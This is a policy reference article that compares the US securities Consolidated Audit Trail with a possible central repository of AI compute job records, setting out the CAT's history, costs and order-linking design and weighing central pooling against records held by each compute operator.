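# The Securities Consolidated Audit Trail as a Model for a Central Repository of Compute Records

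## What the Consolidated Audit Trail is and what copying it for compute would mean

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database of trading in the US securities markets. Exchanges and brokers must report to it every order in listed shares, listed options and over-the-counter shares (those that no exchange lists). Regulators search it to follow an order from firm to firm until it ends in a trade or a cancellation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees these markets, ordered it to be built in 2012. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), which asked the public how the system should change, describes the CAT as the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets, and puts its 2024 volume at 154 trillion events.

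No regulator appears to hold comparable records of large computing jobs, such as those that produce new AI models, though some researchers think regulators should. Whoever builds a repository for these records will have to settle who reports, what a report contains, who pays for the system and who may search it. The builders of the CAT settled the same questions in public over more than a decade, so their choices are a useful but imperfect test case.

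### Orders, brokers and self-regulation

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. An investor gives it to a broker, a firm that trades on behalf of customers. The broker may send it to an exchange, which matches buyers with sellers, pass it to another broker, or split it among several places at once. One customer's decision can therefore leave records at half a dozen companies. Self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which regulate their own members under SEC supervision, do much of the policing. They include every national securities exchange and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. Katten, a law firm, counted 29 SROs as owners of the CAT in November 2026.

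Before the CAT, regulators worked from several partial sources. For decades they sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper. In the late 1980s they replaced the paper with electronic blue sheets (EBS), a system in which brokers keep trade and customer records and send them in a standard format when a regulator asks. FINRA's predecessor had to build an audit trail for Nasdaq shares, the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), under a 1996 settlement, and a group of options exchanges had to build one for options under a 2000 settlement. Each system worked for the area it covered, but records from different systems were hard to match because they often had no field in common. The SEC calls assembling a cross-market history cumbersome and prone to error.

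### From the flash crash to full operation

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The news outlet CNA traces the CAT to this "flash crash", which it says temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. The SEC proposed its audit-trail rule on 26 May and adopted it in July 2012 as Rule 613. Its stated reasons went beyond the crash: trading had become fast, electronic and spread over many venues, and no existing record covered all of them.

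In Rule 613, the SEC ordered the SROs to write a joint plan for the database, then build and run it under that plan. The SEC approved the plan, called the CAT NMS Plan (NMS stands for "national market system"), on 15 November 2016.

In 2017 the SROs picked Thesys Technologies as their contractor. The choice surprised A-Team Insight, a trade publication, which noted that FINRA had missed out on the contract although it already ran OATS. On 1 February 2019 the SROs' joint company, CAT NMS, confirmed that it was moving the project to a new processor. Later that month, CAT NMS's *Industry Update on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2019) explained to brokers how the change affected their deadlines and technical specifications. A-Team Insight inferred that missed deadlines were the most likely cause of the change, and *FINRA to Operate Consolidated Audit Trail System* (2019), an article by the accounting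 firm Cherry Bekaert, blames continued delays that had frustrated the SEC. Nothing points to another explanation, but neither account comes from the parties themselves.

On 27 February 2019, CAT NMS (2019) announced that its operating committee had chosen FINRA over two other bidders. FINRA had recused itself from the vote. SIFMA's *CAT*, a post by the securities industry's trade association, records that the work moved to a new FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT LLC. By May, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 19-19* (2019) was reminding firms to register for reporting by 27 June. Two years after the first award, the job had gone to the organization that ran OATS, the older system that the CAT would later replace.

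On 20 April 2020 the SEC granted relief that let brokers begin reporting in five phases. FINRA switched off OATS on 1 September 2021, after concluding that its members were reporting properly and that CAT data were accurate enough. On 15 July 2024, twelve years after the SEC adopted Rule 613, the SROs told the SEC that the CAT was fully implemented.

The finished system differed from the one the SEC had approved. Its annual budget at one point exceeded four times the SEC's original estimate, and the SEC has since let the SROs remove the personal data that the plan called for. Most recently, the SEC (2026) proposed on 20 November to rescind Rule 613 and bring the CAT under its direct control.

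Regulators use the CAT. CNA mentions that the SEC cited CAT data in the prosecution of an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of someone else's large order).

### Chips, clusters and training runs

"Compute" means computing power. The compute that matters for advanced AI comes from AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a chip register, puts their retail price above $40,000 each. Developers link them in clusters, which are large groups of chips with fast connections between them. In a training run, the developer makes a model by repeatedly passing data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and it also needs chips.

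The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers. One figure that recurs in AI policy is 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a round number for illustration) would need about 7,900 years to perform that many, while a cluster of 32,000 such chips would need about three months. A run of that size is expensive and hard to hide, at least while the chips are together in one place.

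A compute operator is a company that runs a large data center or cluster of AI chips, for its own use or for customers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google commonly rent chips to AI developers, and may know little about the models trained on those chips. A compute job record lists who ran a job, how many chips it used and of what kind, where it ran, and when it started and ended. It need not contain the model, the training data or any information about the job's purpose.

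### Why regulators might want to see large jobs

Much of the interest in tracking compute comes from its being easier to observe than the other ingredients of AI. Chips are physical and few companies own them in quantity, whereas data and algorithms can be copied. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, and its rough location among the things that outsiders could verify today or soon. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a register of where chips are and who owns them would tell a regulator little about how people use them. The paper therefore favors reports of large compute use, which it expects would give a regulator who combined them great insight into the state of the most advanced AI.

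Compute records also have more specific uses. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do, to warn of sudden advances in AI and close loopholes in export controls. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) recommended that the British government gather data on broad compute use and ask leading laboratories to notify it when they begin large training runs.

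The use closest to the CAT's original purpose is detecting a customer who splits work between cloud companies. If the law required a report above some number of FLOP, a developer could train a model partway with one cloud company and finish it with a second, keeping both portions below the threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes this kind of evasion and proposes "compute accounting", a set of techniques for estimating how much compute a customer has used on a cluster, as part of the means of detecting it. Neither cloud company sees the whole run, so somebody has to combine their records, much as somebody had to join the records of separate exchanges before 2012.

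It is unclear how much the argument for pooling records should rely on this case. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) observes that many proposals depend on large, detectable clusters, and that newer methods have made it more feasible to train on scattered hardware. If developers split their runs across several big operators, the argument for pooling gets stronger. But if they use many small sites that fall below any sensible reporting threshold, a central repository would miss those runs, as would a system of requests.

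The United States briefly had a compute reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which was in force from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order covered developers' training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for certain biological models, as well as large data centers and large cloud jobs for foreign customers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) identifies the order's compute threshold as the first to take effect anywhere.

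Bills now before Congress would collect other kinds of information about AI models and data centers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's account of two bills by Senator Mark Warner, describes a public registry of frontier models (the most capable ones) and a requirement that data centers of 25 megawatts or more disclose their water and electricity use. The registry bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill that would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. As described, none of these bills would give a regulator records of individual computing jobs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*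 (2026) expects more legislation on data centers and frontier models next year, but does not predict its scope or timing because the government is divided.

### Earlier proposals

*OHGOOD* is the closest thing to a plan for a central compute registry. (The name stands for Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database; GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.) It proposes an international non-profit body that would keep a register of AI chips. Manufacturers would enter each new chip under an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, and buyer and seller would both confirm each sale. Cloud companies would report rentals within a set period, such as seven days from the start, with less detail for low-risk customers. Owners would report chips that they destroyed or lost. The register would be public by default. The proposal builds on earlier suggestions by Shavit, who wanted a directory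 of chip owners to help check that developers report all their training, and by Baker, who studied how accounts are verified in nuclear arms control.

*OHGOOD* would track who controls hardware. A rental entry comes close to a job record, since it ties a customer to chips for a period, but a company that trains on its own chips would generate no entry beyond the original purchase. *OHGOOD* includes reports on what the chips are doing only among possible later additions. *AI Model Registries* (2024) instead proposes national registries in which each frontier model has an entry that includes the compute used to train it. Such an entry would record the finished run and its total compute, but it would depend on the developer's own account unless someone could check it against the operators' records.

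Other papers have borrowed from finance, but not from the audit trail. *Oversight for Frontier AI* takes its customer checks from banking. *Beyond Training* (2026), which covers oversight of models in use, draws on financial transaction monitoring, drug-safety reporting and aviation reporting. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) lists the US futures regulator's large-trader reporting program and the official preliminary findings on the events of 6 May 2010 in its bibliography, but its subject is AI agents.

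In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. The same year, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Trump administration was weighing an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. Both plans concern testing models. If either went ahead, the United States would have an AI body modeled on the organization that runs the CAT, and an obvious question would be whether that body should have a similar repository for compute records. As far as published work shows, nobody has raised that question yet, and the comparison between the CAT and compute records is original to this reference.

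### Two designs and how to compare them

In a central repository, all operators routinely send their job records to one store, which regulators search directly. The CAT does this for orders. With operator-held records, each operator must keep its own records in a prescribed form and produce them when a regulator asks, which is how EBS works. US securities regulators have both systems, since EBS remained in use after the CAT was introduced. Because the CAT no longer holds personal data, regulators rely on EBS and other older sources more than the SEC expected when it approved the CAT plan in 2016.

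The main differences between a central store and operator-held records are what regulators learn, how soon they learn it, what the arrangement costs and what it exposes. A central store lets regulators learn more, because with operator-held records they must know whom to ask, however good those records are. They can request records from a cloud company they already suspect. But if a developer splits a run between two companies and nobody suspects it, regulators won't ask either company for its records, even if both kept them well.

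Fast reporting probably matters less for compute than for share trading. A flash crash is over in minutes, while a large training run takes weeks or months, so a report that is several days late can still arrive in time to act on. It is harder to estimate a compute repository's cost from the CAT's, because the CAT takes in trillions of events from a great many firms, while large compute jobs are far fewer, and so are the companies able to run them. A compute repository could therefore be small, though it could grow if its builders kept adding fields and lowering the reporting threshold.

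Exposure covers theft, leaks and misuse by people with lawful access. Job records would show which company is training something large, and when. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that reported information might even offer insight into how to advance AI capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with access to every leading laboratory's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage, a problem that FINRA's examinations never posed. Job records reveal much less than the models themselves, but a store of every operator's records would let a single intruder see the whole industry's training schedule. If operators hold their own records, the information stays dispersed, but the regulator has to trust each operator to keep honest records about its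 biggest customers and, in many cases, about itself.

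## Deciding which questions need records from every operator

A central repository costs money and puts sensitive records in one place, so its builder should begin with the questions that no single company's records can answer. A matter that a regulator can settle by asking one firm doesn't justify collecting records from everyone. The SEC came back to this test late, fourteen years after Rule 613. The first question in its 2026 concept release was what regulators must be able to do with trading data, and whether they need the CAT to do it.

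The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted Rule 613, described several "use cases" to show the SROs how regulators would search the data. Some commenters had wanted the SEC to analyze how far the existing audit trails already met regulators' needs, and to state what users required instead of specifying a system. The SEC loosened its technical requirements, told the SROs to estimate costs and benefits in their plan, and postponed its own analysis of the finished system until it had that plan. A compute regulator could do the analysis before it writes the rule.

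### What OATS and COATS left out

Before the CAT, OATS covered shares, and the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System (COATS) covered options. FINRA (2026) lists the gaps in OATS in a letter responding to the concept release. OATS collected orders and trades from FINRA's members but nothing directly from exchanges, so it had no exchange quotes and no record of what happened to an order on an exchange. It also lacked options data and the orders that exchange market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell) placed for their own accounts.

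FINRA filled some of these gaps by arranging with each exchange to receive a copy of its audit trail. It then had to check the data and convert them to a common format before its analysts could use them. Options records stayed separate, so a trader who manipulated a share price to profit from an option on the same share would have left evidence in two systems that weren't designed to work together.

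Much of this followed from who had authority over whom. FINRA can order its members to report but has no power over an exchange, and an exchange can order only its own members to report. As FINRA points out, no SRO can compel every firm that now reports to the CAT. A compute regulator with legal authority over all domestic operators could require all of them to report, but it would have no such power over operators abroad.

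The old audit trails also did not identify the customer who had originated an order, and they could not show that two sets of orders came from the same person. Electronic blue sheets named customers, but only for completed trades, so they omitted cancelled orders.

The SEC judged all these sources by accuracy, completeness, accessibility and timeliness. Completeness is the strongest reason for pooling records, because a regulator can demand accurate and prompt records from firms that keep their own. Accessibility also matters when investigators must combine many files, as they did after the flash crash.

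### Reconstructing the flash crash

After the crash of 6 May 2010, investigators needed a market reconstruction, meaning a timeline of orders and trades across all the venues involved. In their preliminary findings, the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the SEC (2010) warned that rebuilding even a few hours of trading was "an enormous undertaking". It involved thousands of products, millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates those findings to 18 May and the final report to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash.

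So investigators could reconstruct the event from the old sources, but slowly and with gaps. Trade records show that prices fell, but investigators need the order book, the list of unfilled orders at each price, to learn whether buyers had already withdrawn. The CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* analyzes order books and gives detailed data for selected securities. The SEC later concluded, in a passage that FINRA quotes, that the available audit trails were not enough to accurately or comprehensively reconstruct the share order books of exchanges and alternative trading systems (privately run venues that match orders).

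The CAT would fix only part of this problem. The 2010 inquiry covered futures as well as shares, and futures are outside both the SEC's jurisdiction and the CAT. Anyone reconstructing the same afternoon today would still have to get the futures records elsewhere. A compute repository would similarly lack records outside its regulator's authority, and its builder should check whether answering the important questions requires them.

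### Manipulation that spans venues

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to give others a false idea of supply or demand. In layering, the trader places such orders at several prices at once. Suppose a trader wants to buy a stock cheaply. She offers 50,000 shares for sale through one broker on one exchange, at prices a little above the market. Other traders see heavy supply and lower their prices. She then buys 5,000 shares through a second broker on another exchange and cancels every sell order.

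The first exchange has a record of large unfilled orders, which are common among honest traders, and the second has a record of an ordinary purchase. Neither broker sees both, and the blue sheets contain only the purchase. An investigator needs the orders from both venues and a way to tell that one customer placed them. Besides the exchanges, FINRA counts roughly 40 alternative trading systems and hundreds of brokers that fill customers' orders from their own inventory, so there are many places to look.

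Not all spoofing is like this. US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, with spoofing on CME, the Chicago futures exchange. Bloomberg reported that futures exchanges hold most of the order data in their market, and CME's executive chairman had told a Senate committee that CME kept a complete audit trail of every message, order and trade. CME appears to have warned Sarao over several years, and he rebuffed the warnings. A single company therefore had the relevant order records. The difficulties seem to have been acting on those records and getting enough detail to the CFTC, whose director of market oversight told the same committee that it needed more information about particular trades. A central store might have helped the CFTC get that detail, but so would a right to demand CME's records.

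### What regulators have done with the CAT

The best-documented use of CAT data is the $47 million front-running case. Lawrence Billimek traded for an asset manager whose trades were large enough to move prices. According to the SEC's 2022 complaint, he tipped off Alan Williams, who traded hundreds of securities on those tips over more than six years. Williams closed his positions after the price moved. The SEC announced that its staff had used CAT data to uncover the trading and show how Williams profited. Both men pleaded guilty in 2023, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Retiree Gets Jail for $47M Insider Trading Scheme* (2025), which describes the prosecution as one of the first criminal cases based on CAT data.

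The Williams case is a good example of a pattern that appears only when someone compares two parties' trades, but it is weaker evidence that regulators needed the CAT to find it. Front-running produces completed trades, which blue sheets record with the customer's name, so investigators who already suspected Williams could have requested the records from his brokers. The scheme must also have begun by 2016, about four years before brokers started reporting to the CAT, so CAT data can hardly have covered all of it. In a similar case from 2021, in which a trader named Wygovsky allegedly used relatives' accounts, the SEC credited "sophisticated data analytics tools" in a statement that didn't name the CAT. The CAT's particular contribution was probably to let staff search for such a pattern before they had a suspect's name, though the public account of the Williams case doesn't establish that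 they worked this way.

FINRA describes more routine uses, such as searching CAT data for layering, spoofing, insider trading and manipulation across products, and checking whether brokers got their customers the best available terms. It also uses the data to decide what to examine at a member firm, so it has to request fewer records. FINRA states that the CAT has "undoubtedly strengthened" detection, but it supports this with a list of uses and gives no count of cases or comparison with earlier years. Neither FINRA nor the SEC appears to have published a measurement of the benefit, such as how many investigations began with a CAT search or how much the data shortened them.

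The SEC's cost cuts provide some indirect evidence that joining records is the useful part of the CAT. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) let the SROs delete data more than three years old, drop some functions of an online search tool, and stop making provisional links between reports unless a regulator asks for them. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) says the changes limited functions for which regulators had little demand. The SEC kept the final order histories and the anonymous code for each customer, which separate audit trails could not supply.

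### Whether the benefits justify the cost

Citadel Securities (2025), a large trading firm that has to help pay for the CAT, writes that brokers and their customers have paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees, on top of billions to connect their own systems. It argues that the money could have been better spent. It also quotes SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, who called the CAT a "system that one would expect to find in a dystopian surveillance state". *Project 2025*, a conservative plan for government, went further and demanded the CAT's abolition. CNA notes that Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chair, contributed to the plan.

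Yet Atkins's SEC decided to keep the system. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the agency concluded in its November 2026 proposal that the CAT remains a necessary regulatory tool and that the problem is how the SROs govern it. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, takes a similar position in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, which asks the SEC to run the system and fund it through its own budget request to Congress. FINRA wants the same, though as the parent of the CAT's operator it has a reason to defend the system.

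*SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reported that the exchanges defended the CAT in June 2026 by telling the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" if it gave the system up. That is plausible, since OATS is gone and was never a full substitute. But the lack of a fallback is partly a result of building the CAT and retiring what came before. It is a reason not to abolish the CAT now, but it is little evidence of whether the system was worth billions of dollars in the first place.

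The builder of a compute repository faces the second of these decisions, since no repository exists yet to abolish. The evidence for the CAT's benefit is a plausible account and one well-documented case, while its cost is known and large. I would not conclude from this that the critics are right, because deterred fraud and faster inquiries are hard to count.

A compute regulator can avoid the same uncertainty by first asking several operators for their records of one customer and noting how long the answers take and what they leave out. This will give it a baseline, which the SEC never publicly set.

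### Sorting the questions about compute

The table lists questions that a compute regulator might want to answer, with the records that each one needs.

| Question | Records that answer it | What a central store adds |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute has one customer used in total? | Those of every operator that served the customer | Finds operators that nobody thought to ask |
| Do jobs at several sites belong to one training run? | Those of all the operators involved, including detailed logs | Reveals jobs that overlap or follow one another |
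| Did someone carry out a large run without reporting it? | Job records, developers' declarations and evidence of who owns chips | Makes the comparison possible across the industry |
| How much compute goes into large jobs nationally? | One periodic total from each operator | Very little |
| Did a declared run match its declaration? | Those of the operator that hosted it | Nothing, if there was only one host |
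| What happened in an incident? | Detailed logs of the operator where it occurred | At most, a pointer to other operators |

A customer's total compute use is the clearest case for joining operators' records, because each operator can count only the compute it provided. The total is easy to calculate once the records share a customer identifier.

A run divided between providers is harder to identify. Suppose a company's job ends at one cloud provider on a Friday and another job of similar size begins at a second provider the following Monday. The company may have moved a half-trained model, or it may have finished one project and started another. Even here, a central store of job records would only give the regulator a reason to ask. To settle the matter, the regulator would need more detailed evidence from the operators, such as logs of a large file transfer between the two sites.

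Unreported runs are hard to detect because a repository contains only what somebody reports. If a cloud company reports a customer's job and the customer doesn't, the regulator can find the omission by comparing their records. But if a company trains on its own chips and reports nothing, the repository will have no record of the run, however many other operators report faithfully. The regulator would need outside evidence, such as a chip register, which might show that the company owns 100,000 chips when its job records account for only 60,000. The other 40,000 could be idle, broken or running small jobs, but the regulator would know to ask about them. The CAT has a similar gap, since FINRA notes that it receives no records of trading away from the firms and venues that must report.

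One operator's records are enough to check most declarations. For example, a developer might declare a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP when its cloud provider's records show 20,000 chips at work for 60 days. At the illustrative speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, those chips would have performed about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the declared amount. The discrepancy could have an innocent cause, such as chips that spent half their time waiting for data, but the regulator can investigate it without any other operator's records.

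Incidents also tend to start at one operator. If an intruder takes over a customer's account and uses its chips, investigators will want login records and network logs, which a job record would not contain. If the trail leads to a second operator, they can go there next. A central store helps far more when investigators have no trail to follow and must search for a pattern.

### What changes when there are few operators

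FINRA alone oversees more than 3,200 firms. A regulator that asked every firm for one trader's orders would have to collect and combine thousands of replies, then start over for the next trader. A compute regulator could ask all the large operators a similar question in an afternoon.

Suppose the law requires a report of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten operators could host part of one. Each operator sends the regulator a list of customers that used at least a tenth of that amount, 10²⁵ FLOP, over a set period. A customer who used less than 10²⁵ FLOP at every operator used less than 10²⁶ in total, so anyone who reaches the threshold within the period must appear on at least one list. The regulator can then ask the other nine operators about that customer. Ten short lists and a few requests would give the regulator much of what a central store would.

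With 3,200 operators, the same guarantee would require a cutoff of about 3 × 10²² FLOP. At the illustrative speed, 1,000 chips would perform that much computation in less than a day. Many ordinary customers would therefore appear on the lists, and the regulator would end up with something close to a central repository.

This calculation should use the number of operators able to host a useful part of a run, which could be much larger than the number that own most of the chips. If five companies owned 80 percent of the suitable chips and a hundred smaller ones shared the rest, a developer trying to avoid notice would rent from the smaller ones. Covering all 105 would mean lowering the cutoff to about 10²⁴ FLOP. A count of the smaller operators is therefore more useful for judging the need for a central store than the market share of the largest cloud companies. The method also fails if a customer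 rents under several names, but a central store fails too if it cannot tell that the names belong to the same customer.

Concentration also weakens the case for pooling because some records can't be checked against a second party's. When a broker routes an order to an exchange, both report it to the CAT, so comparing their reports can reveal that one is false or missing. A cloud company and its customer could provide the same kind of check. But some of the largest operators develop AI models themselves, and a company that trains on its own chips has no counterparty. Sending its records to a central store would give the regulator a copy of the company's own account and no other party's records to compare it with.

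## How the audit trail collects, links and corrects order records

Before the CAT can compare a broker's report of an order with an exchange's, it has to match the two reports. This is difficult because the broker and the exchange number their orders separately. The builders needed a method that could match them automatically, trillions of times a year. That method accounts for most of the system's design and many of the disputes about it.

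### What firms report

A firm must report when it receives a customer's order or creates one of its own (origination), and again when it sends the order elsewhere (routing). Whoever receives the order must report that too (receipt). Later reports cover changes to the order (modification), its withdrawal (cancellation) and any trade that results (execution). If a firm then divides the shares among several accounts (allocation), that also needs a report. For example, a fund manager might buy 10,000 shares in one order for four funds.

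The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) sets out what brokers must send. The table lists the main contents of each report, except the time and the security.

| Event | Main contents of the report |
|---|---|
| Origination | The firm's order number, a code for the account, the type of account holder, the order's terms |
| Routing | The order number, a number for the route, the sender, the destination, the terms as sent |
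| Receipt | The sender and its route number, the receiver's own order number, the terms as received |
| Modification | The order number, any earlier number, the new terms, who asked for the change |
| Cancellation | The order number, the quantity cancelled, the quantity left, who cancelled |
| Execution | The price, the quantity, the order or account on each side |
| Allocation | The account that receives the shares, the quantity, the type of allocation |

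Besides price and size, the SEC's list of order terms includes how much of the order is displayed, whether a seller is selling short, how long the order lasts and any special handling instructions. For an option, the report must also give the strike price, the expiry date and whether the trade opens or closes a position.

The full specification is much more detailed. It runs to more than 400 pages and defines 39 kinds of event for shares, with separate sets for single options and for packages of several options. A firm must report when an order moves between its own desks and when it splits a large order into smaller ones. The CAT NMS Plan's companion guide for brokers, *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2022), starts with the example of a firm's own order that goes to an exchange and trades there.

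Brokers had to build their systems while the rules were still changing. CAT LLC, the company through which the SROs own the system, published version 4.0.0 of the specification in June 2020 and had revised it twenty times by July 2023. One revision added a field for multi-part options orders in January 2021, and another removed it in February. Firms once had to send a second file describing each data file, but from July 2023 the system rejected these second files.

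Trading firms already send each other orders in a common format, the Financial Information eXchange (FIX) protocol. One source of trouble may have been that many firms took the data for their reports from downstream "ticket" systems instead of from these messages. Two industry groups, SIFMA and the Financial Information Forum, told the SEC in 2023 that reports based on FIX messages might have made it easier for senders and receivers to report the same thing. FINRA CAT, which runs the database, accepts several formats and has to convert them, and the SEC says its staff have seen this cause problems in interpreting the data. In its concept release, the SEC asked whether to adopt FIX or another industry standard.

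### Clocks and sequence

The specification has a separate appendix on synchronizing clocks, because investigators often need to know which of two events happened first. Suppose a trader cancels a large sell order on one exchange and buys on another 10 milliseconds later. If the first exchange's clock runs 20 milliseconds ahead of the second's, the records will show the purchase before the cancellation, which is the sequence an investigator would expect from spoofing.

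More generally, if every clock is within a tolerance *d* of the true time, two timestamps establish the order of events only when they differ by more than 2*d*. With an illustrative tolerance of 10 milliseconds, the order is uncertain when the timestamps differ by 20 milliseconds or less. Recording timestamps in nanoseconds doesn't help, because the clock can still be wrong by 10 milliseconds.

Some events have no machine timestamp when they occur. When a broker takes an order by telephone, it marks the order as manual in its report, and certain reports have a second field for the time the order entered an electronic system. The gap between the two times can matter, for example if the broker traded for its own account in between.

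The CAT joins the reports of a single order without relying on clocks. An exchange cannot accept an order before a broker has sent it, so once the CAT has matched the route and the receipt, their sequence is known even if the timestamps disagree. Comparing separate orders does require precise clocks, so they matter a great deal to trading surveillance. They would matter less for computing jobs that last for weeks.

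### From separate reports to one order history

The plan calls its linking method a "daisy chain approach". Each firm keeps its own order numbers, and each report contains enough information for the repository to find the next report. The repository follows these links and assigns the same CAT-Order-ID to every report in the chain. Firms don't need to know that ID or who else handled the order.

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the whole order to Broker B, which sends 600 shares to Exchange 1 and 400 to Exchange 2. Exchange 1 fills all 600. Exchange 2 fills 100, and Broker B cancels the remaining 300. The reports might look like this, with invented numbers and simplified keys.

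| Record | Reporter | Event | Numbers in the record | What joins it to the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broker A | New order, 1,000 shares | A-17 | Start of the chain |
| 2 | Broker A | Route to Broker B | A-17, R-1 | A-17, to record 1 |
| 3 | Broker B | Receipt from Broker A | R-1, B-42 | R-1, to record 2 |
| 4 | Broker B | Route of 600 to Exchange 1 | B-42, R-2 | B-42, to record 3 |
| 5 | Exchange 1 | Receipt of 600 | R-2, X-5 | R-2, to record 4 |
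| 6 | Exchange 1 | Execution of 600 | X-5 | X-5, to record 5 |
| 7 | Broker B | Route of 400 to Exchange 2 | B-42, R-3 | B-42, to record 3 |
| 8 | Exchange 2 | Receipt of 400 | R-3, Y-9 | R-3, to record 7 |
| 9 | Exchange 2 | Execution of 100 | Y-9 | Y-9, to record 8 |
| 10 | Broker B | Cancellation of the route, 300 | B-42, R-3 | R-3, to record 7 |
| 11 | Exchange 2 | Cancellation of 300 | Y-9 | Y-9, to record 8 |

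The actual match must also use the order's sender, recipient and date, because two brokers could easily use the same route number.

A regulator who starts from the trade on Exchange 1 can now work backwards from X-5 through R-2, B-42, R-1 and A-17 to the customer's account at Broker A. Exchange 1 never knew who the customer was, and Broker B need not have known either. Only record 1 originally contains the account's code, but the repository copies it to the other records when it links the chain. If one of those records fails to link, it can't be connected to the customer or placed in the order's history.

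The chain depends on two-sided reporting, in which sender and receiver both report a routed order. Suppose Broker B mistakenly enters R-7 instead of R-1 in record 3. The repository then cannot match Broker A's report of sending the order with Broker B's report of receiving it, so the order's history splits into two fragments. Error feedback goes to both the firm that filed an unmatched report and the firm named in it, so both brokers learn of the problem. If Broker B had reported nothing, Broker A's route report and the two exchanges' receipt reports would all have pointed to the omission.

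This check has gaps. If a firm receives an order directly from a customer and neither routes nor fills it, no other firm has a record to compare. If the firm fills the order itself, the CAT can compare the firm's report with the trade report it must file with FINRA. The chain also stops when an order goes to a foreign market or to a US company outside the CAT. Since December 2024, the repository has not linked options market makers' quotes, because the SEC dropped the requirement to save money.

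Some large trading firms think two-sided reporting is wasteful. The FIA Principal Traders Group, which represents firms that trade with their own money, urged the SEC to end "duplicative reporting of orders and cancellations sent to exchanges". Citadel Securities wants the CAT to rely on the exchanges' data when it can. They have a point about records 10 and 11, which cover the same cancellation. But record 4 contains information that record 5 lacks. It is the only record with both R-2 and B-42, and without it the trade on Exchange 1 can be traced only as far as Broker B. Broker B could put B-42 in its message to the exchange, and the exchange could report it. That would eliminate a report, but it would require changing the messages and would remove the check on the exchange's version. The SEC rightly asked commenters whether one-sided reporting would be materially less accurate, and it could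 test this on the data it already has.

### The timetable

In securities notation, T is the day of the trade and T+1 is the day after. The SEC (2026) approved changes in March 2026 that produced the following timetable, in Eastern Time.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Firms and exchanges report the day's events |
| T+1, noon | FINRA CAT completes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
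| T+2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see raw data, without links |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Firms resubmit corrected reports |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see corrected and linked data |

FINRA CAT checks submissions in stages. It acknowledges each file, tests the file as a whole, then tests the individual records for missing or impossible values, such as a cash instruction with no amount. Last, it looks for the other records that each record should link to. A report whose own contents pass every test can still fail at this last stage because another company made a mistake.

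Brokers and exchanges define the reporting day differently, which complicates the matching. A broker's reporting day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m., while an exchange's runs from midnight to midnight. If a broker routes an order to an exchange at 5 p.m. on a Tuesday, the exchange must report it by Wednesday morning, but the broker has until Thursday morning. The two reports to be linked can therefore arrive a day apart even when both are on time.

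Regulators used to get linked data sooner. The plan originally required a first version of the links by noon on T+1, and the SEC later accepted 9 p.m., with the final version at T+5. FINRA CAT now makes the first version only on request. Regulators who ask before 4 a.m. on T+2 should get it by 9 p.m. that day. Later requests take about 14 hours, and each request costs an estimated $8,000 to $12,000. CAT LLC told the SEC that the SROs did not need this early version, and proposed to let only senior SEC officers request it. The SEC decided to let the SROs' regulatory staff request it too, in case of a major market event. It noted that T+6 is still an improvement on OATS, whose data took until T+8.

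The CAT gives regulators no information while a crash or a manipulation is in progress. Exchanges can watch their own order books live, and the SEC has a system that collects public and private price feeds, but nobody can see that day which customers are behind the orders across all the markets. After the flash crash of 2010, the CAT would have provided a full set of linked records for shares and options in about a week, which is too late to intervene but far sooner than investigators managed without it.

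### Errors and late records

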